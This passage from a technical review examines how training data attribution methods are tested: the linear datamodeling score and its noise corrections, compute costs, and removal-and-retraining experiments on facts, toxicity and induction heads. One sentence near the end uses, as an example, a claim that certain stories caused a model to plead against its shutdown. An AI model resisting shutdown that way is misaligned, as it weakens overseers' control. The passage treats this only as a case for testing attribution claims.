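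One defense of the additive test is that almost every attribution method is already additive. Park and colleagues note that additivity follows from the first-order approximation in influence functions and is an axiom in datamodels. The LDS therefore tests an assumption already built into these methods. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no additive method can be good where training is not smooth, so training should be made smoother. The near-perfect results on fine-tuned language models support their argument for random removals of up to 5%.

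That defence applies only to the changes the test makes to the training data. A random half of the corpus has about a one in a trillion chance of leaving out all forty copies of the page about the moon. Every retrained model will almost certainly have been trained on the page, so a method can give every copy a score of zero without doing worse on the test, even though the model's knowledge of the moon may depend on those copies.

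### The strongest documents for a query

The same problem affects any query that depends on a handful of documents. Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of documents add up, the LDS is roughly the correlation between a method's scores and the true influences across all training documents. A few strong documents then count only for their share of the total squared influence.

Suppose ten documents each shift the output by 1 unit and a million others each shift it by 0.01, half of them up and half down. The ten contribute 10 to the total squared influence and the million contribute 100. A method that scores the million perfectly but gives the ten zero would have a correlation of 0.95. A method that scores the ten perfectly but gives the rest zero would have a correlation of 0.30, even though it is the better method for finding where the output came from.

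Removing less data from each model makes it harder to measure the effect of a single document. When 300 models each lack a random 1% of the data, any given document is missing from only about three of them. The 300 models are enough to test the sum of many small effects, but three noisy comparisons give little evidence about one document.

Heidari and colleagues removed all the groups that taught one required relation and compared the real change in performance with the change that each datamodel predicted. One of the nonlinear datamodels had done much better than the linear one on random subsets, with an error of 0.271 against 0.669. On the targeted removal, its error was 6.3, against 2.7 for the linear one. Its better fit to random subsets did not carry over to the kind of change an investigator would care about.

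However, scores that fit random subsets well have identified strong examples in at least one case. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels, which are fitted only to random subsets, to choose training images whose removal should change a classifier's answer. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen images, or 0.4% of the training set, was enough to make the models misclassify the test image. But these datamodels drew on hundreds of thousands of training runs, which provide far more information about each image than the few hundred in a typical LDS test.

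Bae and colleagues found that the two kinds of test usually favoured the same method. In an exception on CIFAR-10, SOURCE no longer had the highest LDS when the methods averaged over ten models, but it was still the best at finding the images whose removal would flip a prediction. A method with a higher LDS can therefore be worse at finding the top documents.

### Errors of scale

Because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, multiplying all of a method's scores by a thousand leaves its LDS unchanged. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to show them on the same plot as the real losses. MAGIC's predictions needed no rescaling. So a high LDS does not justify a statement such as "without these documents, the probability would fall by ten points", unless the experimenter has also compared the sizes of the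 predicted and actual changes.

An error in a single score, however, can greatly lower the LDS. If the method in the four-document example had given C a score of 10 instead of 0, every subset with C would have moved to the top of the predicted order, and the LDS would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.14. Gradient methods are prone to such outliers because long or unusual documents can have very large gradients.

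In a large corpus, a single false score can do only limited damage. If a method is perfect except for one document with an enormous false score, and each model is trained on a random half of the data, that document splits the models into those trained on it and those not. The other scores still order the models correctly within each group, and the rank correlation is 0.5. If each subset leaves out only 1% of the data, almost all the models are in the same group and the correlation is still 0.98. With random halves, a second false score much larger than the first would cut the correlation to 0.25, and a third, much larger again, would cut it to about 0.13.

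A method can get a low LDS because one document has a falsely high score or because its scores are mediocre throughout, and the LDS doesn't distinguish the two. The low LDS is fair even in the first case, because the false document would also top the list that an investigator reads. But deleting that one entry or scaling all gradients to equal length, as TrackStar does, might repair the method, whereas nothing so simple would help if the scores were mediocre throughout. Printing the largest scores for each query is a quick way to find out which problem a method has.

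The LDS is an average over queries that gives each one equal weight, however large or small its influences. Chen and colleagues designed one method to recover the sizes of the influences and another to raise the LDS. With 100 backward passes for 500 queries on CIFAR-10, the first had a relative error of 0.16 and an LDS of 0.34, while the second had a relative error of 0.78 and an LDS of 0.45. Queries with large influences dominate the error measure, so a method can get most of the total influence right while doing poorly on the many queries with small influences. The method with the smaller error is therefore better for finding which data matters most to the model overall, and the one with the higher LDS is better for predicting how removing data affects an average query.

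## Sampling error and retraining noise in the linear datamodeling score

An LDS also depends on how many models researchers train to measure it, and that number varies widely. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random subsets, for a total of 500 runs. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used 50 subsets. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about an open software library, used 400 retrained models to test four methods on GPT-2.

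Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how a limited number of runs shifts the score. They found that retraining noise, randomness in the attribution method, and too few subsets each usually lower it. Experimenters can correct for much of this effect without training more models.

### Why retraining noise lowers the score

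The LDS compares a method's predictions with F(S), the output of models trained on each subset S, averaged over all possible seeds. A real experiment has only R seeds per subset, so it measures F(S) plus some noise. If the noise of a single run has variance σ_ε², the noise in an average of R runs has variance σ_ε²/R.

Let G(S) be the method's prediction and σ_F² the variance of F(S) from one subset to another. The ratio λ = σ_ε²/σ_F² then compares the noise with the signal that the method is trying to predict. The Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of their ranks, is the covariance of two quantities divided by both standard deviations. The training noise has nothing to do with the predictions, so it leaves the covariance with G(S) unchanged. But it raises the variance of the measured outputs from σ_F² to σ_F² + σ_ε²/R, which equals σ_F²(1 + λ/R). The result is the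 attenuation formula:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904. Adding subsets does not remove it, because the formula holds even for infinitely many subsets.

Vary and colleagues estimated the median λ over queries for three tasks. The table shows the correlation an experimenter would measure for a method whose true correlation is 0.50.

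| Task | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, small network trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| WikiText-2, fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| QNLI sentence matching, fine-tuned BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With the usual five seeds, a method that predicted F(S) perfectly would score only 0.77 on CIFAR-10, but 0.96 on WikiText-2. Equally accurate methods can therefore score 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on WikiText-2. For any one query, retraining noise lowers every method's score by the same factor, so comparing methods on one benchmark is safer than comparing scores across benchmarks.

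A confidence interval does not reveal how much retraining noise attenuates the score. Quirke and colleagues, for example, computed theirs by resampling the 400 retrained models. Their interval shows how much the score would vary with a different draw of models, but every resample has the same amount of noise per subset and therefore the same attenuation.

### Subtracting the noise

Averaging over more seeds reduces retraining noise, but for a fixed total of T runs it leaves fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less certain. Vary and colleagues show that with the best balance of seeds and subsets, the bound on the error shrinks only as T^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs.

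Their alternative estimates the noise and subtracts it:

1. Train at least two models with different seeds on each subset, and average their outputs on the query.
2. Compute the variance between the seeds of each subset, and average it over the subsets. This estimates σ_ε².
3. Compute the variance of the averaged outputs across subsets and subtract σ_ε²/R. The remainder estimates σ_F².
4. Divide the covariance between predictions and averaged outputs by the standard deviation of the predictions and the square root of that remainder.

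On CIFAR-10 with two seeds, the averaged outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2, or 2.72, in units of σ_F², so a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would appear to have 0.30. The differences between seeds show that 1.72 of this variance is noise, and subtracting it brings the corrected correlation back to 0.50. In practice, every quantity here is an estimate with its own error, but with this correction the bound on the final score's error shrinks as T^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes four times as many runs instead of eight.

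In the experiments, the uncorrected scores levelled off where the attenuation formula predicts, while the corrected scores kept improving as the number of runs grew. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over 20 seeds. The correction can fail on very noisy queries, where the subtraction may leave a variance that is near zero or negative. Vary and colleagues therefore keep the corrected variance to at least a quarter of the measured variance. With two seeds, this limit leaves some attenuation in queries with λ above 6.

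Comparing a new method with published five-seed scores requires the attenuated score. Dividing the corrected correlation from two seeds by √(1 + λ/5) estimates it. This estimate matched the accuracy of real five-seed averaging with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings, depending on the task and the method. On GPT-2, it needed 2.3 to 3.3 times fewer.

The derivation concerns Pearson correlation, but the LDS uses ranks. If predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, the two are related by

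Spearman = (6/π) · arcsin(Pearson/2)

so a Pearson correlation of 0.50 becomes a Spearman correlation of 0.48. Vary and colleagues checked this in 220 combinations of task, method and number of runs. After they allowed for the limited number of subsets, the average gap between the real and the expected difference stayed below 0.006.

### Randomness in the attribution method

Attribution scores are noisy too, because most methods compute them from a single trained model, and TRAK's random projections add more noise. Averaging the scores over an ensemble of E models reduces this noise. Bae and colleagues found that averaging raised the LDS substantially, particularly for TRAK, influence functions and SOURCE.

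A large ensemble is expensive, so Vary and colleagues forecast its score from a small one. If c is the ratio of noise to signal in the attribution scores, the forecast from K models to E models is

LDS(E) ≈ LDS(K) · √((1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E))

They estimate c from the differences between the members of the small ensemble and convert between Pearson and Spearman as above. If c is 2 and two models together score 0.30, the forecast is 0.39 for ten models and 0.42 for an unlimited number. In the experiments, forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured score on CIFAR-10 and BERT and within 0.005 on GPT-2, except for the noisiest version of TRAK on CIFAR-10, which needed five models to estimate c reliably.

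This forecast serves a different purpose from the correction for retraining noise. Noise in the retrained models is a flaw in the test, so subtracting it measures the method more fairly. Noise in the attribution scores is part of the method and affects anyone who uses them. An investigator studying a deployed system usually has only one trained model, so the single-model score is the relevant one, even if using ten models would work much better.

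Differences in ensemble size can also make published scores hard to compare. Vary and colleagues averaged EK-FAC scores over ten fine-tuned GPT-2 models and got a five-seed LDS of 0.464 on WikiText-2, close to the 0.468 reported in earlier work. Quirke and colleagues got 0.257 for EK-FAC with the same model and dataset, using a single checkpoint. The experiments also differed in batch size (8 against 64) and number of queries (481 against 50), so ensembling may not explain the whole gap.

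### Too few subsets

Even with no noise, a Spearman correlation computed from a few subsets is too close to zero on average. Each subset's rank depends on how it compares with the other subsets in the sample, and with a small sample these comparisons are crude. The size of the bias depends on Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between two orderings. It is the share of pairs of subsets that both lists put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. With M subsets and a true Spearman correlation ρ, the bias is

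bias = 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1)

For a Pearson correlation of 0.50 and normally distributed data, ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33. The average measured score is then too low by 0.004 with 100 subsets, by 0.014 with 32 and by 0.09 with four. An estimator that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 removes the bias:

corrected score = ((M + 1) · measured Spearman − 3 · measured τ) / (M − 2)

The example with four documents and six subsets had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Two of its 15 pairs of subsets are in the wrong order, so τ is 0.73. If the six subsets had been a random sample from a much larger set, the corrected score would be (7 × 0.89 − 3 × 0.73)/4, which is 1, even though the method got four of the six ranks wrong. The correction is right on average but can be far off for a single query.

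The correction works because an LDS averages over many queries. For one query, an estimate from 32 subsets is typically off by about 0.15, far more than the bias. Averaging over 2,000 queries shrinks the random errors but leaves the bias, which then makes up most of the error. On CIFAR-10, Vary and colleagues found that 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and that four subsets gave an error of 3.2% of the score.

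Each subset in that experiment had 40 seeds, so even the sample of four subsets required 160 runs, although a second experiment with five seeds per subset showed similar gains. Vary and colleagues drew the small samples from the same 300 subsets that supplied the reference score, so the reported error excludes any error in the reference score itself. This lowers the reported error equally for both estimators, so it does not undermine the comparison of 32 with 96.

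### Published sets of retrained models

Vary and colleagues have published the results of 28,000 training runs, so that others can compute an LDS for these tasks without retraining:

| Task and model | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Runs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 | 40 | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 481 |

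The library described in quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)* offers trained checkpoints for four tasks, with one model for each of 100 subsets. The checkpoints let a user measure queries that nobody chose in advance. But estimating retraining noise takes at least two models per subset, so it can't be done with these checkpoints alone. If the noise on the library's CIFAR-10 task resembles what Vary and colleagues measured, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score about 0.24.

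The corrections rely on assumptions that hold only roughly. The proofs require independent seeds and subsets, but the GPT-2 runs use the same seeds for every subset. Reusing seeds reduces the noise by cancelling any effect a seed has on all subsets alike, but makes the runs dependent. The conversion from Pearson to Spearman assumes a normal distribution, and the GPT-2 outputs depart further from one as more seeds are averaged. The resulting errors were small, at most 0.004 in a separate check.

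A larger uncertainty is that every test used a small model, and none involved pretraining a language model. BERT and GPT-2 started from fixed pretrained parameters, so initialisation added little or no noise. In pretraining, λ could be much higher. If each document's influence shrinks as 1/N, as the influence function predicts, the variance of F(S) across random halves of a corpus of N documents also shrinks as 1/N. Ten times as many documents would then make λ ten times as large, unless the noise also shrank. Nobody has published a measurement of λ for pretraining that would settle this.

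### Letting someone else do most of the retraining

Another way to save compute applies when one party has already run a compute-intensive attribution and another wants to check it. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, consider a developer who pays people for their data in proportion to its influence. The data suppliers can't afford thousands of training runs, and the developer has a reason to cheat.

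A simple check is to train models on a few random subsets of the data and measure how well the developer's scores predict their outputs. The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision, not the size of the dataset. This check measures only the size of the error, so if the average squared error is 0.22, the checker cannot tell whether that is the best any additive scores could do or whether better scores would reach 0.022. A developer could therefore halve every score, and every payment, and blame the larger error on the difficulty of the problem. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) would not detect this because it ignores scale.

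Karchmer and colleagues therefore compare the error of the submitted scores with the lowest error that any additive scores could reach. Estimating that minimum does not require finding the best scores. The idea is to train models on pairs of partly overlapping subsets and measure how strongly their outputs agree. Let r run from 0, for independent subsets, to 1, for identical ones. The average product of the two outputs is then

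h(r) = B₀ + B₁r + B₂r² + …

where B₁ comes from documents acting separately and the later terms from documents acting in combination. The lowest possible error is h(1) − B₀ − B₁. The checker measures h at a few values of r and fits a curve to get B₀ and B₁.

To reach a precision of ε, this takes on the order of 1/ε³ training runs, and the protocol passes most of them to the developer:

1. The checker sends the developer a list of about 1/ε³ random subsets, with a seed for each, and secretly marks about 1/ε² of them.
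2. The developer trains all these models and returns them with the attribution scores.
3. The checker repeats the marked runs and stops if any result differs from what the developer sent.
4. The checker uses the developer's models to estimate the lowest possible error.
5. The checker trains about 1/ε² further models on new random subsets to estimate the error of the submitted scores, and accepts the scores if this error exceeds the lowest possible one by no more than ε/2.

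Ignoring constant factors, if ε is 0.1, the developer would train 1,000 models and the checker would repeat 100 of those training runs. If the developer had faked 50 of the 1,000 runs, the checker would have about a 0.5% chance of missing all of them. With ten fakes, that chance would be about a third, but ten fakes would have little effect on the estimate in step 4.

If both parties follow the protocol and the scores are the best possible, the checker accepts them with probability at least 1 − δ. If the scores are more than ε worse than the best, the checker accepts them with probability at most δ, however much computing power the developer has. The checker's work grows as log(1/δ)/ε², and checking many queries at once adds only a logarithmic factor.

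This is a theorem without experiments, and the constant factors could be large. A precision of 0.01 would already require tens of thousands of runs by the checker. The proof leaves out retraining noise by treating a model's output as a fixed function of its training subset. Step 3 requires training runs that two parties can repeat closely enough to compare. Both parties need the full training data, which few developers would hand over. A strict checker could also reject honest developers who use gradient methods, since these usually fall well short of the best additive scores. Karchmer and colleagues suggest setting ε loosely enough to allow for this.

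### How many pretraining runs a sound score needs

Two seeds on each of 100 subsets is a reasonable starting point for measuring an LDS for pretraining. In tests by Vary and colleagues, scores from 200 such runs were generally within about 0.01 of the five-seed score they were meant to reproduce. That is precise enough to tell good methods from poor ones, given that Quirke and colleagues measured 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar.

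The noise in pretraining is unknown and could change this number. A pilot of 20 subsets with two seeds each would give a first estimate of λ, and its 40 runs would count towards the final total. Vary and colleagues' bound on the error of their corrected score is proportional to (1 + λ/R)√(R/T). For a fixed number of runs T, the bound is smallest when R, the number of seeds per subset, is about λ. With λ at 3.4, as on CIFAR-10, two seeds are nearly as good as the ideal three or four. With λ at 34, about 34 seeds would be best, and the same precision would take roughly ten times as many runs.

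Real training can take more GPU-hours than the rule of thumb behind the earlier estimates predicts. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language model evaluation, reports that 20 runs of a model with about a billion parameters took 23,000 GPU-hours, or 1,150 each. The runs used five times the recommended amount of text, or roughly 100 billion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 420 GPU-hours per run, so the estimates below for the other two models may be too low by a factor of nearly three. All prices assume $2 per GPU-hour.

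| Design | Runs | 154 million parameters, half of C4 | 1 billion parameters, measured cost | 8 billion parameters, half of C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 subsets, 2 seeds, corrected | 200 | $41,000 | $460,000 | $2.1 million |
| 100 subsets, 5 seeds, uncorrected | 500 | $100,000 | $1.2 million | $5.3 million |
| Corrected, with λ about 34 | 2,000 | $410,000 | $4.6 million | $21 million |

These prices exclude computing the attribution scores and training the full-corpus model or models that the methods use to compute them. An academic group could afford the smallest model if the pilot shows λ is low. At 8 billion parameters, even the cheapest design costs about a hundred times as much as training the model once on the whole corpus.

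## Removing high-ranked documents and training again

Removal and retraining tests the top of a method's ranking, which random subsets barely touch. It can also take fewer runs than an LDS, because each retrained model lacks a group of documents chosen to have a large effect. A full test has five steps:

1. Choose a query, or a set of queries about one behaviour, and a measure such as the share of questions the model answers correctly.
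2. Rank the whole corpus with the attribution method and delete the highest-ranked documents up to a fixed budget.
3. Train several models on what remains, each with a different seed.
4. With the same seeds, train control models on the full corpus, on the corpus without an equal number of random documents, and on the corpus without the documents that BM25 ranks highest.
5. Compare models that share a seed and average the differences.

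Random removal measures the effect of having less data, and the BM25 control tests whether the method does better than word matching. If documents differ in length, the removal budget should be set in tokens, because a method that favours long documents would otherwise delete more text than the other methods.

Testing each query separately takes many training runs. Park and colleagues ran such a test on a small model that matches photographs to captions. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they deleted the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained ten times. The model's similarity score for the pair fell by 0.36 on average. Deleting the pair's 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and deleting the examples that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect. With three methods, 100 pairs and ten seeds, testing a single deletion size takes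 3,000 runs. Most tests on language models instead delete one combined set of documents for many queries.

### What open recipes provide and what a run costs

Most commercial developers keep their data, code and settings secret, so removal tests depend on projects that publish them. The research group EleutherAI trained its Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. It published the text, its order, the code and checkpoints from throughout each run. The Allen Institute for AI released the same kinds of material for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose corpora contain roughly 4 to 6 trillion tokens. DataComp-LM, a testbed for comparing ways to select training data, supplies a large pool of web text, fixed training code and several standard model sizes, so researchers can test the deletion of high-ranked documents as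 another selection rule.

The estimates below use the same rule of thumb and GPU price as before, so they may again be too low. The last column gives the price of 32 runs, with eight seeds each for the full corpus, random removal, removal by BM25 rank and removal by the attribution method's rank. It excludes the cost of computing the attribution scores.

| Recipe | Tokens in one run | GPU-hours | One run | 32 runs |
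|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters, small corpus | 4 billion | 2.7 | $5 | $170 |
| DataComp-LM, 412 million | 8 billion | 14 | $28 | $900 |
| Pythia, 160 million, full corpus | 300 billion | 200 | $400 | $13,000 |
| Pythia, 1 billion, full corpus | 300 billion | 1,250 | $2,500 | $80,000 |
| DataComp-LM, 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 4,000 | $7,900 | $250,000 |
| Pythia, 12 billion, full corpus | 300 billion | 15,000 | $30,000 | $960,000 |
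| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 4 trillion | 117,000 | $230,000 | $7.5 million |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 6 trillion | 800,000 | $1.6 million | $51 million |

A university group could afford the training runs in the first few rows of the table. The removal experiments published so far are either near the top of the table or use fine-tuning, which is even cheaper.

If a model's checkpoints are published, an experimenter can resume training from one of them and delete documents only from the part of the corpus that follows, so only the remaining steps have to be run. Matlin and colleagues suggest changing the data at the end of training as a low-compute first test of an uncertain attribution. This method cannot undo the effect of anything the model saw before the checkpoint.

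### Removing the sources of fifty facts

The most informative removal tests on language data use fine-tuning. FTRACE-TREX contains 1.56 million training examples taken from encyclopedia abstracts, each labeled with the facts it states. Park and colleagues used it to fine-tune mT5-small, a pretrained language model with 300 million parameters, on filling in missing names. They picked 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Then they deleted one of three sets of examples, fine-tuned again, and averaged the results over eight models.

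| Deleted set | Examples deleted | Share of the data | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 1.1% | 34 points |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 1.2% | 10 points |
| All examples labelled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 0.7% | 12 points |

The last row is surprising because a model trained without any labelled source for the 50 facts should have known almost none of them, yet it still got 88% right. Park and colleagues offer several explanations. The labels may contain mistakes. The model may combine examples, working out which country the largest pyramid is in from one example that places it in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. It may also guess from patterns of wording, for instance that someone from Korea is a "Korean" after reading that someone from Bulgaria is a "Bulgarian". TRAK was much worse than BM25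 at finding the labelled sources, but the examples it found had more effect on the model.

This experiment had no control for retraining noise. Park and colleagues chose facts that the fine-tuned model got right, so they took its accuracy to be 100%. If a retrained model then missed a fact by chance, that counted as an effect of removal.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, repeated the test with such a control. They fine-tuned the same model with nothing removed under eight new seeds, and it answered 86% of their 50 facts correctly on average (range 80% to 92%). Retraining alone therefore lowered accuracy by 14 points, even though they had excluded facts that the model learned only late in training. If Park and colleagues' models varied as much, the 10 and 12 points for BM25 and the labelled sources could be entirely noise, while about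 20 of TRAK's 34 points would remain.

Yu and colleagues also compared the methods after deleting the same number of examples for each. They deleted each fact's next-ranked example in turn, skipping any already deleted, and stopped at 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 examples. The last number is the count of labelled sources for their 50 facts. The table shows the fall in accuracy relative to the control models with the same seeds.

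| Deleted set | 2,000 deleted | 5,000 deleted | 11,522 deleted | Labelled sources in the largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 9 points | 10 | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, negative log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, negative log-odds | 18 | 28 | 44 | 27% |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% |
| Gradient dot product, negative log-odds | 8 | 22 | 22 | 17% |
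| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% |
| All labelled sources | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% |

Deleting the labelled sources again had little effect, but TRAK's original advantage did not reappear. Deleting the examples ranked highest by TRAK's published version lowered accuracy by 8 points, no more than deleting the labelled sources did. This does not cleanly refute the original result, because Yu and colleagues computed TRAK's scores from one trained model instead of ten, deleted fewer examples, and left formatting tokens out of the loss.

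The rows marked "negative log-odds" come from a change to the gradients. The usual loss on a token to which the model gives probability p is −log p. The alternative is −log(p/(1 − p)), and the two gradients are related by

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the alternative

After fine-tuning, a model often predicts a fact confidently in the examples that taught it, so the usual loss gives those examples small scores. When the model gives a token a probability of 99%, the usual loss has a hundredth of the gradient of the alternative loss. Switching to the alternative raised TRAK's effect at the largest budget from 8 points to 40. Scoring each example by only its ten highest-scoring tokens raised EK-FAC's effect from 44 to 46, a difference within the noise.

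The gap between 44 points for EK-FAC and 15 for BM25 is large enough to trust. Smaller gaps are less certain, because Yu and colleagues retrained only one to three times for the sets chosen by BM25 and by the labels. Their standard errors of 1 to 5 points also cover only the variation between seeds, not the choice of facts. If a method makes the model lose 40% of the facts, a different random choice of 50 facts would typically move the result by about 7 points.

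Deleting high-ranked examples can also affect facts other than the ones being tested. The EK-FAC deletion that lowered the score on the 50 facts by 44 points also lowered it by 15 points on thousands of other facts of the same kinds, such as other people's birthplaces, and by at most 4 points on facts of other kinds. Yu and colleagues conclude that the highest-ranked examples include some that teach the general pattern of an answer. For BM25 and the labelled sources, the drop on similar facts was 1 to 2 points. An experimenter who measured only the 50 facts would have overestimated how much the deleted examples taught about those facts specifically.

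Besides its leave-one-out test, *LoRIF* deleted top-ranked and bottom-ranked groups from the full corpus to see whether the scores were useful for choosing data. Using both ends of the ranking checks the sign of the scores as well as their size. Deleting the top group should make the model worse on the queries, and deleting the bottom group should make it better or at least do less harm. A method that finds unusual documents with large gradients, whatever their direction, would fail this check even if both deletions changed the model a lot.

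### Toxic text in a corpus of web pages

A model may learn a fact from a few hundred sources, but it can learn a broad behaviour such as toxic language from text throughout the corpus. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tried to remove toxic language from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, trained from scratch for four epochs on a billion tokens of web text. They collected prompts with toxic continuations, computed the average gradient for those continuations, and used EK-FAC to score every training document against it. They then deleted the highest-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of documents and retrained.

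An automatic classifier measured toxicity in 25 short continuations that the model generated for each test prompt. Deleting up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the corpus lowered it by 33%, but also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 21%. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%.

Coalson and colleagues blame the small effect on scoring whole documents, which can be thousands of tokens long. Most tokens in a toxic document are harmless, and common words and punctuation raised scores although they had nothing to do with toxicity. But the effect could also be small because the remaining 90% of documents held enough toxic text to teach the behaviour, or because the EK-FAC scores contained errors. Deleting documents and retraining can't distinguish between these explanations when the effect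 is small.

Their own method, IF-Guide, then changed several things together:

- It subtracted the average gradient for non-toxic continuations, which cancels much of the influence of common words.
- It scored individual tokens and looked for documents where tokens above the 99th percentile were dense.
- It selected at most 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones.
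- It left those tokens in the corpus but reversed their loss, so that training pushed the model away from predicting them.

The resulting models were up to ten times less toxic than ordinary ones, with little loss of fluency. This is a good result for detoxification but weaker evidence about attribution. A model penalized for predicting a token learns something it would not learn if the token were absent, so the experiment doesn't measure what those 2% of tokens contributed to the original model's toxicity. Leaving the same tokens out of the loss, with no penalty, would come closer to measuring that. Coalson and colleagues preferred the penalty because they expected models to keep learning from whatever toxic text remained.

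### Removal that delays a behaviour

Whether a removal test finds an effect can depend on when the effect is measured. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head raises the probability of "B". They used the behaviour of one such head as the query, instead of a piece of text, and computed influence functions with EK-FAC over that head's parameters only.

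They worked with Pythia models of 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Scoring the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored every sequence in the stretch of training when the heads form. They then retrained with the original settings, data order and seeds, but ignored the gradients of the highest-ranked sequences, at most 10% of the total. In separate runs, they inserted extra copies of those sequences instead. As controls, they deleted or inserted the same number of randomly chosen sequences.

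Deleting the high-ranked sequences delayed or weakened the heads, adding extra copies made them form sooner, and random deletion had a negligible effect. With further training, the heads reached similar strength in all the models. Testing only the finished models would therefore have missed the sequences' effect on how the heads developed. The heads grew noticeably even when the experimenters masked a random 95% of the sequences in the window.

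Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that many kinds of text teach this skill and that the highest-ranked sequences only teach it faster. Those sequences were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX and long runs of the same few characters. The top 10% of sequences held up to half of the total positive influence, so the scores alone might have suggested that the model needed a small group of sequences to learn the skill.

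They also ranked data for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but judged full retraining too expensive at those sizes, so they only inspected the highest-ranked text. By the estimate above, training the 7-billion-parameter model once would cost about $230,000.

### When a removal has no effect

Removing true causes of a model's behavior can have no effect if the corpus contains enough redundant copies. Suppose a model learns a fact whenever its corpus holds at least five copies of a page, and the corpus holds forty. If an attribution method finds 34 of them, removing those leaves six, and the retrained model still learns the fact. If another method finds 36, removing those leaves four, and the retrained model doesn't learn it. The first method would seem to fail completely and the second to succeed completely, although they are nearly equally good, having found 85% and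 90% of the copies.

The FTRACE-TREX results suggest that text can substitute for removed documents without copying them. Yu and colleagues tested 50 facts with about 230 labelled sources each. Deleting all of these sources lowered the model's score by 9 points, whereas the deletions that lowered it by 40 points or more removed only about a quarter of them. Other text that never states the facts must have helped the model answer.

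One way to look for substitutes is to increase the number of deleted documents in stages. If an effect appears only after the deletion reaches a certain size, that suggests the smaller deletions left enough substitutes behind to hide it. Another way is to compute the ranking again on the retrained model, which relies on the remaining documents, and delete its highest-ranked documents too. This adds a second round of scoring and training, and each round removes more text that may matter for other reasons.

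A null result is also weak evidence if the experiment used too few seeds. With a standard error of 3 points, an experiment would usually miss a 4-point effect. Reporting the smallest effect the experiment could have detected would let readers tell strong evidence of no influence from a weak test.

### When a removal succeeds

If removing the high-ranked documents changes the behaviour far more than random removal does, the removed set mattered. The test gives little information about any single document in the set, because reversing the ranking within the set would not change the result. The 44-point fall after removing EK-FAC's set of 11,522 examples could have occurred even if 9,000 of them had no effect. As with the LDS, the sizes of the scores need a separate check.

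An experimenter could also delete the top half and the bottom half of the ranked list in separate runs to test whether documents near the top matter more than those further down. In the FTRACE-TREX test with eight seeds, this would add 16 fine-tuning runs for each method. Removing one document at a time would bring back all the problems of leave-one-out retraining, including the noise.

Testing other abilities is just as important. Deleting all of a corpus's biographies would probably make a model worse at any question about a person, so a method that ranked every biography high would do well on a test that only asked about one person's birthplace. Yu and colleagues measured losses on related facts, which can catch this. For a claim that certain stories caused a model to plead against its shutdown, an equivalent check would test whether a model trained without them is also worse at writing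 fiction or dialogue in general.

### What takes the place of the deleted text

An experimenter who deletes documents must also change something else about training. Stopping earlier gives the new model fewer training steps. Repeating the remaining documents to fill the gap gives each of them more weight, about 11% more if 10% of the corpus was deleted and twice as much if half was. Adding fresh text keeps the amount of training and repetition constant, but the fresh text may itself teach the behaviour.

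The choice hardly matters for the largest deletion tested by Yu and colleagues, which removed 0.7% of the examples. It could explain part of the loss of fluency when Coalson and colleagues deleted half the corpus. Matlin and colleagues cite studies of models with up to 7 to 9 billion parameters in which filtered data was better at first, but unfiltered data overtook it once training had repeated the smaller filtered pool many times. The same deletion could therefore look helpful in a short run and harmful in a long one.

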